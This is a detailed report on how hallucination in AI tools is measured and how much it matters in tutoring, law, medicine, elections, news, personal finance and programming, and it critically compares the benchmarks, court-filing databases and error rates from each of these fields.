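Teachers can judge a tutoring tool's replies on more than accuracy. In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, two experts marked 249 exchanges between programming students and a chatbot on five points: whether the chatbot identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance, offered accurate guidance and suggested the right next step. Teachers can use the same points to judge feedback on a history essay. The supplier will need to know whether the tutor missed the mistake or found it and explained it badly, and marking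 these points separately shows which happened.

It is harder to measure whether pupils notice errors, because someone has to show them errors. Evaluators could run a small trial in which they plant a few errors in one lesson, with the consent of pupils and parents, and the teacher goes through every one before the lesson ends so that pupils don't leave believing them. Tutors in the SmartTest classes went over the correct answers with students after each session for the same reason. The evaluators would record the share of planted errors that pupils report, separately for beginners and for pupils who already know the topic, and for pupils still learning English if there are enough of them.

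To find out whether the tool helps pupils learn, the school has to test them without it, preferably a week or more later. Scores from practice with the tutor reflect both what pupils know and what the tutor has just told them. The school should compare the tool with what pupils would otherwise do, which may be to use a textbook, work through a worksheet with answers or wait for the teacher. Pupils could still learn more from a tool that makes some errors than from a worksheet that nobody marks.

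Students' opinions are worth collecting but can't replace that test. In a survey after the SmartTest classes, 42 of the 55 students who took part named instant feedback as one of the tool's most appealing features. When Alimardani and Jane asked students which feedback they would choose first, 17 of 33 preferred to wait a day or more for their human tutor, and 9 chose SmartTest. Yet about three-quarters would rather have SmartTest than no practice questions.

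Finally, the school should record how long errors last. A teacher who reads a random sample of conversations each week can record which false statements pupils copied into their notes and whether anyone corrected them. If the tutor invents an Act of Parliament on Monday, the pupil can correct her notes when the teacher points out the error on Friday, but if nobody reads the conversation, she may repeat the error in the exam.

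## Law and medicine: specialist tools and severe errors

Lawyers and doctors know far more about their subjects than pupils do, and many use AI tools built for their profession. They should therefore encounter fewer false answers than pupils and catch a larger share of them. But an error they miss can lose a client's case or injure a patient. Patients and people without a lawyer also ask chatbots medical and legal questions, with no professional to check the answers.

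### A test of legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three paid legal research tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. These two companies have long dominated American legal research. Each tool retrieves documents from its company's own legal collection. For comparison, the team put the same questions to GPT-4 without search.

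LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", but neither company had published evidence for its claim.

The team preregistered its 202 questions by putting them on public record before running the test, so it could not choose questions based on the tools' failures.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
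|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A practice question for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one group of US states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a named case |

An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains anything false or cites a source that does not support its claim. For example, a tool might correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning. That answer is a hallucination because the case has nothing to do with marriage. If the tool made the same statement without a citation, the answer would only be incomplete. An answer that accurately describes a case is also a hallucination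 if the case comes from the wrong state or a later court has overturned it.

LexisNexis used "hallucination" more narrowly, promising only that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would never hallucinate. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real case decided by another judge.

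| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, a higher rate than the specialist tools. These tools compare less well in the last column, which is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it left most questions without a complete answer. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers rather than the law itself, and those articles did not cover many of the questions. When it answered fully, it was wrong nearly half the time. Magesh and colleagues found that the full answers of the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

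With 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 17% runs from about 12% to 23%, and for 33% from about 27% to 40%. Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth, who had not seen their labels, regraded 48 answers and gave the same label for 85% of them (kappa = 0.77).

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were spread evenly and independently through the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its error rate from 17% to about 26%. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

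### Errors behind real citations

Most of the examples Magesh and colleagues describe involve real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court held, and stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI said a rule about searching cars was still valid and cited the case that had abolished it. In another answer, it said a Missouri law against camping on state land was in force, citing the decision that struck the law down.

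A lawyer who only checks that the linked case exists will miss all of these. Westlaw's tool also took some statements from overturned cases without citing them. The team suspects that the software removes links to overturned cases after the model has used their content. If so, the statements most likely to be wrong are the hardest to check.

The two main tools tended to hallucinate for different reasons. Searches that missed the best sources contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. It therefore makes sense for Lexis+ AI users to look for a more relevant case, and for Westlaw users to read the cited case closely. Questions with false premises caused few problems, as every tool often corrected the premise except Ask Practical Law AI, which mostly declined to answer. For these questions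 only, the graders also accepted a reply that the tool could find no relevant source.

LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the test and restated its promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". In doing so, the company accepted that the text around the links can be wrong. Even the narrower promise is open to doubt, since Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases from 2025. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted it after the team had published its first results, so the team tested that tool in late May 2024, at least a month after the others.

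The results describe the tools as they stood in spring 2024, so a law firm choosing one today needs newer figures. The questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues do not present 17% to 33% as the rate lawyers encounter in daily work. The test still refuted the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination.

### Newer tests and the Harvey benchmark

A 2025 study compared AI tools with human lawyers on legal work. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, the assistant from Harvey, a legal AI company, scored highest among the AI tools on five tasks and beat the lawyers on four. CoCounsel, from Thomson Reuters, beat the lawyers on all four tasks it entered. High scores are weak evidence of how often a tool hallucinates, because a polished summary can score well and still contain an invented clause.

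*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, May 2026) introduced a test in which an AI agent receives an instruction and a client's files and has to produce a finished document. Artificial Analysis released its own version in July, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). In a typical task, the agent reads the contracts of a company for sale, finds the clauses that a change of owner would trigger, and writes a report for the deal team. It earns credit only if the report meets every criterion on a list. At launch, the best of the 28 models, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 14.2% of tasks, and 13 models did so on none.

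The July version had no separate check for invented content. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds one. Three model judges compare the finished work with the client's files, and a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance. These are five of the fifteen top entries as of early December 2026, all at maximum effort:

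| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model on the list, but it also had the most material hallucinations, at more than three for every two tasks. A firm that compared the models only on the criteria would have missed this risk.

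Results from Vals AI, which runs Harvey's benchmark without the hallucination check, also suggest that the check affects how models rank. Wonder Full completed 23.3% of tasks in Vals AI's run and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.3%, but Astra is ahead in Harvey's results, which include the check. The two companies use different software and grading, so the check may not be the only reason for the reversal.

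Hallucination accounts for few of the leading model's failures. Astra for Law 6.2 averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or three or four in 120 tasks, which could have lost it credit on about 3% of them. It failed most of the other tasks because it missed at least one criterion. If a model had a 94.4% chance of meeting each criterion, independent of the others, it would meet 27 out of 27 only about 21% of the time. Many of the model's failures are therefore probably omissions or weak analysis, which a hallucination rate does not count.

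The figure of 0.03 per task and the 17% from 2024 come from different kinds of test, so comparing them doesn't show whether legal hallucinations have become less common. The Harvey tasks mainly test faithfulness, because the agent receives the relevant files and the judges check its work against them. Magesh and colleagues tested whether a tool could find the governing law among millions of documents and describe it correctly, and they counted small errors as well as material ones. The Harvey results may also reflect bias in the judging, since one of the three judges is an OpenAI model and OpenAI's models have the lowest hallucination counts. Artificial Analysis reports that it found minimal favouritism of this kind and averages the three judges' results to reduce it further.

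Harvey has also tested AI-written briefs. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Any of these errors can lose a case, though only the last is a hallucination under Magesh and colleagues' definition.

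### The database of court decisions

In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Their brief cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a public list of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, since April 2025. The list includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on false AI-generated material, and makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Many entries involve no punishment, only a warning or an order to explain.

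The list has grown quickly. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. The database showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 there in October, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 on 23 November. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

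Most of the people who filed the false material had no lawyer. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Most of the rest involved people such as judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

The database seldom identifies the tool at fault. In 466 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, the tool field reads "implied" or "unidentified". Among the 117 that name a tool, ChatGPT or a GPT model appears about 57 times, but 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers. In Charlotin's entries for late April 2026, one lawyer who had used CoCounsel cited an invented case, and two who had used LexisNexis products cited ten invented cases between them. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court's warning,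 in another case involving CoCounsel, that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

### Why the count is not a rate

The database can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many court filings people prepared with AI. The 2,334 bad filings would be 2.3% of 100,000 such filings, or 0.02% of 10 million. The number of bad filings is also uncertain, because a filing enters the database only if someone noticed the error, a court wrote about it and Charlotin found the decision. People without a lawyer account for more entries than lawyers do, but this doesn't show that they check less carefully, since nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

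The errors that courts notice are probably not typical either. An invented case is easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing. The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested more often misdescribed real cases, and a busy judge may accept such a description without checking it. The database also records misrepresented cases and false quotations, but it probably misses a larger share of these than of invented cases.

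The problem appears to be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Some of that fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years, but the database held 712 cases at the end of 2025. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, he found more than 200 of the earlier decisions after the year had ended, and the latest quarters will grow in the same way. Courts may also have stopped remarking on errors that no longer surprise them, or the errors may have become harder to spot. Charlotin does not think that there are "that many cases, all things considered", which may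 well be right but can't be proved from the database.

Medical publishing has a count with a denominator. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked the references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers for works that do not exist. Fortune (2026) gives the results:

| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 0.035% |
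| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 0.22% |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 0.36% |

Unlike the court database, these figures support the claim that the share of affected papers rose about tenfold in three years. But they are not error rates for AI tools, because the denominator includes papers whose authors never used one. They also cover only references to works that don't exist. The check would miss a real study cited for something it never found, just as a check for invented cases misses a real case that is misdescribed.

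The harm can spread beyond the paper. The Decoder reports that the invented references often appear in review articles, which summarise earlier research and help shape clinical guidelines. A doctor who follows a guideline has no practical way to tell whether part of its evidence was invented.

### Scoring risky wording in medical advice

Wrong answers to a patient can differ enormously in the harm they do. A plain error rate gives the same weight to a chatbot giving the wrong year for the discovery of insulin as to one wrongly telling a patient to double their insulin dose.

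Savan Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Hallucinated Medical Advice*, published in February, proposes to score medical answers by how dangerous their wording could be if a patient acted on it. Software searches each answer for phrases in six categories:

- instructions to start, stop or change a treatment
- statements that the patient must not take or do something
- doses and schedules
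- advice on whether to seek urgent care
- names of high-risk drugs, such as insulin and blood thinners
- expressions of certainty without support

Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand. Advice not to see a doctor, for instance, weighs more than advice to see one urgently. The score for an answer is

score = sum of the weights of the phrases found / (1 + log(1 + length of the answer))

where the length is in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model handles. Suppose "stop taking" has a weight of 3 and "warfarin", a blood thinner, a weight of 1. An answer of 40 tokens that contains both scores 4/(1 + log 41), or 0.85 with natural logarithms. The division keeps long answers from scoring high merely because they have room for more phrases. It also means that the same instruction in an answer of 200 tokens scores only 0.63, although a patient who follows it stops the same drug.

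Doshi tried the method on 200 made-up patient questions, such as whether to take extra medication for a blood pressure of 170/100. The main test used three small models from one family, FLAN-T5, which are far weaker than today's chatbots.

| Model | Answers with a treatment instruction | With a prohibition | With advice on urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13.5% | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| Base | 2.5% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
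| Large | 31.0% | 3.0% | 33.5% |

None of the answers gave a dose. The three models answered in clearly different ways, which a single error rate might have hidden. Questions that invited treatment advice also raised the scores substantially, so an assessor who tests only neutral questions may underestimate how much risky wording the models produce.

The method is limited because it uses wording as a proxy for harm. As Doshi acknowledges, it does not measure whether an answer is correct, which makes the table hard to interpret. In one test question, a patient with several hours of chest tightness and shortness of breath asked whether to wait it out at home. "Go to the emergency room" is good advice there, but it raises the score. The large model gave advice on urgency in a third of its answers, and the small model did so in one answer out of 200. If many of the questions called for such advice,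 the small model may have been more dangerous.

Dangerous answers can also score low. "This usually passes by morning" might keep the same patient at home without containing any phrase on the list. Failing to mention a dangerous drug interaction adds nothing to the score, because the software can only find phrases that are there. Negation can also cause false alarms, since a simple search for "stop taking" would flag "do not stop taking your warfarin".

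Doshi also measures how similar the question and answer are in meaning, to identify risky advice that has little to do with what the patient asked. It found a small number of such answers. Most of the high-scoring answers were at least moderately relevant, as one would expect of plausible bad advice. For example, "Yes, take an extra tablet" is a relevant reply to the question about blood pressure.

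The score is most useful for deciding which answers a doctor should read first. If a health service has 5,000 chatbot answers but its clinicians have time to read only 300, they could read the 200 with the highest scores and 100 drawn at random from the rest. Without the random sample, they would miss any errors in the lower-scoring answers.

OpenAI's HealthBench takes a more direct approach. According to Artificial Analysis, it contains 5,000 health conversations, graded against criteria written by physicians. These criteria can credit a model for advising a patient to go to hospital when the symptoms call for it, which Doshi's score would treat as a sign of risk.

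### Grading severity in clinical notes

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. The note should match what the doctor and patient said, so most of its errors are faithfulness errors. An assessor needs to count omissions separately and ask clinicians how serious each error would be if the next doctor relied on the note.

These made-up errors show why severity needs a separate grade:

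| Error in the note | Kind | If the next doctor relies on it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient teaches chemistry, and the note has physics | Wrong detail | No effect on care | Minor |
| "No chest pain", though nobody asked about it | Invention | The doctor may rule out a heart problem | Major |
| The patient's penicillin allergy is missing | Omission | The patient may receive penicillin | Major |
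| The pain is in the left knee, and the note has the right | Wrong detail | The patient may have a scan of the wrong knee | Major, but easy to catch |

Suppose one product makes 30 errors in 100 notes, one of them major, and another makes 10 errors in 100 notes, four of them major. A hospital that compared only the totals would buy the second product, which would be the wrong choice if the difference in major errors is real. With only 100 notes from each product, that difference could easily be due to chance. Major errors are rarer than errors in general, so a test needs more notes to measure them.

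Clinicians should grade the errors without knowing which product wrote which note. They may disagree about severity because it depends on the patient. A missing allergy is trivial if the patient will never need the drug, but no one can know that when the note is written or graded. It is therefore safer to grade each error by its worst reasonably likely outcome, and to record separately how easily a doctor or patient would notice it. The Harvey benchmark applies a simpler version of this idea by dividing hallucinations into material and minor.

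### Who checks, how soon an error shows, and whether anyone can undo it

Litigation has a safeguard that medicine lacks, which is an opponent with a reason to find the mistake. After a lawyer files a brief, the other side reads it, and so does a judge. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. Hicks sets out what catches each one:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | A free search of court records |
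| A real case that doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A case that a later court has overturned or set aside | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision |
| An argument that hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The free search covers more than 18 million citations, and software can use it to check every citation in a brief at once, so a firm has little excuse for filing an invented case. The other checks take skill and time. Magesh and colleagues argue that a lawyer who verifies every statement and citation loses much of the time the tool was meant to save.

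Legal work outside the courts has no such opponent. If a contract misstates who must consent to a sale, nobody might notice until the company is sold. People may discover a mistake in a will only after the person who signed it has died.

In medicine, the doctor who held the consultation is the best person to check an AI-generated note of it, because later readers were not in the room. The check is most reliable within minutes, before the doctor's memory fades. After that, the note becomes the evidence of what happened, and other doctors may copy any errors into letters and referrals. Patients who can read their own records can also check them, particularly the details of their allergies and medication, but they may not recognise an error in clinical language.

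Courts can undo many of their errors. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Charlotin saying that some lawyers still win "because they were right on the merits". His database shows higher courts reversing decisions that rested on invented law. In May 2026, Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order and sent the case back after both a prosecutor and a judge had relied on false citations. In April, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award that cited four cases and a scholarly work that did not exist.

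Correcting these errors can be slow and expensive, and traces of them can remain. A New York judge warned in January that they waste the other side's time and money as well as the court's, AFP reports. An Iowa appeals court treated a self-represented woman's arguments as abandoned because she had offered no valid authority for them. Real decisions now mention invented cases, which a later researcher might take for real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the legal databases have chosen to represent these cases.

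Hospitals can also correct their records, but a correction doesn't undo a dose already given. Some medical errors are obvious immediately, such as when a patient reacts to penicillin. Others are never noticed, because the patient would have got worse anyway or recovers despite the advice, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Complaints and incident reports will therefore miss many medical errors, much as the court database misses misdescribed cases.

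| Situation | Who checks the answer | When an error is likely to show | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's court filing | The lawyer, the other side and the judge | Often before the court rules | Usually, at a cost |
| Filing by someone without a lawyer | The other side and the judge | Often before the court rules | Sometimes, though the person may lose the argument or the case |
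| Contract or will | The lawyer | Perhaps years later | Often not |
| Clinical note | The doctor, sometimes the patient | At once or at a later visit, if ever | The record, yes; treatment based on it, often not |
| Patient's question to a chatbot | Nobody | When the patient's condition changes, if ever | Only if the patient seeks help in time |

A single average for "high-stakes" questions, such as the one OpenAI reports for medical, legal and financial prompts together, cannot show how law and medicine differ. A comparison of error rates in the two fields should at least use the same method for both. *HalluHard* does this with 250 questions on legal cases and 250 on medical guidelines. A model playing the user asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and graders check whether the cited sources support the claims.

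Even if error rates were equal, the people most at risk would be those who have no professional to check the answer. If someone files a brief that cites an invented case, opposing counsel or the judge will probably point it out. A patient with chest tightness who reads that it usually passes by morning has nobody to correct the answer and only a few hours to question it.

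## News, elections, personal finance and programming

People who ask a chatbot about the news, an election or their pension seldom have a professional to check the answer. Several organisations tested chatbots on such questions in 2025 and 2026 and published failure rates from 0% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they defined failure. In programming, by contrast, software can check much of what a model writes, so the harm can fall even if the error rate stays high.

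### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks of a benchmark in which the British charity put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand against five criteria:

- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
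- **Transparency:** the chatbot names good sources, admits uncertainty and separates opinion from fact.
- **Timeliness:** the information is current.
- **Consistency:** the answer stays materially the same over time and under different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** the answer is balanced and doesn't amplify misinformation.

A true answer that names no source can still lose marks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. However, the models repeatedly presented outdated information as current and rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases a chatbot clearly failed on consistency, and one model stopped answering coherently.

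Daily repeats alone don't show whether an answer changed by chance or because a web page or the product itself had changed.

The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British public services and found that each model's answers varied widely in quality. Giving the models example answers made their replies shorter and less accurate, so a developer who puts examples in a tool's instructions should test the tool with and without them.

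Sometimes a product changes so much that an earlier assessment no longer describes what many users see. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that on about 2 February 2026, Google began replacing its AI summaries on election questions with lists of links. The summaries had averaged 225 words, and the new format had nine. Before the change, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned the state's official election website, but none of the link lists did. The summaries came back on a few later days.

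### Election questions in English and Spanish

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 responses from six chatbots in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, their report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. They wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions for each of ten US states, and asked each question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on. They compiled a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources before marking the responses. A model then flagged possible faults, and seven analysts gave each response a label.

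In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in some other way. Incomplete answers got the main point right, but a voter who followed one could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
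| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60% to 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Each figure is based on 150 answers and has a margin of error of roughly five to eight points, so the test can't distinguish between the four lower models in English. The overall drop in Spanish, from 71% to 55%, is much too large to be due to chance. Omissions account for about two-thirds of it, even though the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones. Outdated and inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. On the simple question of whether people can vote by mail in a given state, 77% of the English answers were complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones.

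Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, published before the 2024 election, also reported that most models did worse in Spanish, though it counted a broken link as an inaccuracy and the 2026 study did not. The developer of a bilingual helpline can't assume that an error rate measured in English holds for the other language.

Some of the outdated answers could have caused people to lose their vote. If Arizona officials cannot match the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days after the election, but the rule for 2026 was five calendar days. This change moved the deadline from Tuesday 10 November to Sunday 8 November.

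Responses also depended on how directly a question asked about a rule. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about the number directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 responses mentioned the number, and 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. A test with only narrow questions would have missed these omissions.

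The models did better on the leading questions, refuting the false or misleading claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirming it in at most about 2%. They did worse on vaguer claims that fact-checkers find harder to settle. For example, only Grok refuted a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

These rates don't describe American voters' typical experience. The team chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which should raise the error rate. It also tested five of the six models through APIs instead of the apps that voters use.

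For a 2026 election study, States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026, none of 402 responses did. But at least 79 of these were Google's link lists, which contain no statements that could be wrong, and the second round covered three states instead of six. Even so, with no errors in the remaining 323 responses, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.9%.

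A chatbot could misinform voters by leaving out candidates. When States United asked who was running for governor, 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists omitted at least one declared candidate. Every name on such a list may be real, so counting false statements would not reveal the omission, but readers will probably assume the list is complete.

At the other extreme, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by Forum AI in which four chatbots failed on 90% of election questions. An answer failed if it had a problem with accuracy, bias or sourcing. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of the answers failed only because of bias or sourcing.

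### A strict standard for financial answers

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a test by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about topics such as mortgages, student loans and inheritance tax, and ran each question five times. The 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules and needed exact figures, they failed 88% of the time.

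An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Like the Harvey legal benchmark, this standard makes tasks with many requirements harder to pass. If a model had an 87% chance of including each required item, independently of the others, it would pass 43% of questions with six items and 12% of questions with fifteen. Saturn reported these same pass rates, 43% overall and 12% for hard questions. The drop could therefore come largely from hard questions having more required items, even if the models handled each item equally well.

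The breakdown of the failures is more informative than the total:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some general way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Outdated guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other types, which Randall doesn't list | 36.1% | 21% |

The last column multiplies each share by 57%. Invented rules and outdated guidance together affected about 5% of answers. If all the "other" failures were false statements, such as wrong sums, and the incomplete answers contained nothing false, the total would be about 25%. The share of answers with false content is therefore probably between 5% and 25%, well below the headline figure of 57%.

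Saturn's customers compete with free chatbots for the public's attention, so the company benefits if the chatbots do badly. That is a reason to check the questions it used, though not proof that its figures are wrong. An assessor who wants typical questions could draw them from search trends, as the consumer group Which? did when it chose 15 common money questions to test five free AI tools.

Saturn also found that free models failed more often than paid ones (63% compared with 49%). This matters because people who can't afford a financial adviser are more likely to use a free model and to have nobody check its answers.

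### News assistants

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the best-known test of chatbots on news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answers kept opinion separate from fact.

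At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. More than half of the failing answers (25 of the 45 percentage points) therefore had no major accuracy problem. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* gives Gemini's failure rate as 76%, but this is much higher than its share of false answers because many of the failures were due to poor sourcing.

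Poor sourcing still does harm, because readers can't check a claim they can't trace, and a broadcaster may get the blame for something it never reported. The judges also had a stake in the results, since they work for broadcasters, which lose audiences to AI assistants.

The study was a second round, following a BBC test published in February 2025, and it found some improvement. The EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but there seems to have been no third round so far. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, which describe models that their makers have since replaced.

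Newer tests of how chatbots handle false stories have had mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than ordinary search engines to repeat them uncritically, while AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same month, the charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake content then circulating online, both before and after it had published articles on that content. A news tool needs to be tested on stories from the past few days, because good results on well-known falsehoods may not carry over.

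### The headline figures side by side

| Test | What counts as a failure | Headline rate | Answers with false or outdated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, States United, second round | A factual error | 0% | 0% |
| Elections, de la Fuente and colleagues, English | An incomplete, outdated or inaccurate answer | 29% | 12% |
| Elections, de la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish | The same | 45% | 18% |
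| News, EBU and BBC | A significant issue of any kind | 45% | 20%, major problems only |
| Personal finance, Saturn | Any required item missing or wrong | 57% | Roughly 5% to 25% |
| Elections, Forum AI | A problem with accuracy, bias or sources | 90% | About 36%, factual errors only |

Elections have both the lowest and the highest headline rates. The rates in the last column are closer together, but they still can't be used to rank the subjects, because the tests also used different models, dates and questions. A published rate is more useful when it is broken down by type of error. A news publisher may care most about the 31% of answers with serious sourcing problems, and a pension provider about the 3.5% with invented rules.

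### Requests for software that does not exist

Programmers build on packages, ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. They may ask an AI assistant to use a package that nobody has published. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy, across six programming languages. Some require nonexistent software, and others require something mathematically impossible, such as compressing every possible file to a smaller size. They also wrote 91 solvable requests that differ from the impossible ones by a small edit, and gave both sets to 17 open-weight models.

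On the impossible requests, the models wrote code with no basis in reality 54% of the time. They refused 31% of the time and gave sound answers in the remaining 15% of cases, such as code that corrected a misspelt package name. A model judge labelled the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests but only 5% of the solvable ones, so the 54% is not an error rate for everyday programming. If one real request in fifty is impossible, the overall rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 54%, or about 6%. The models refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they could be more cautious without becoming less useful.

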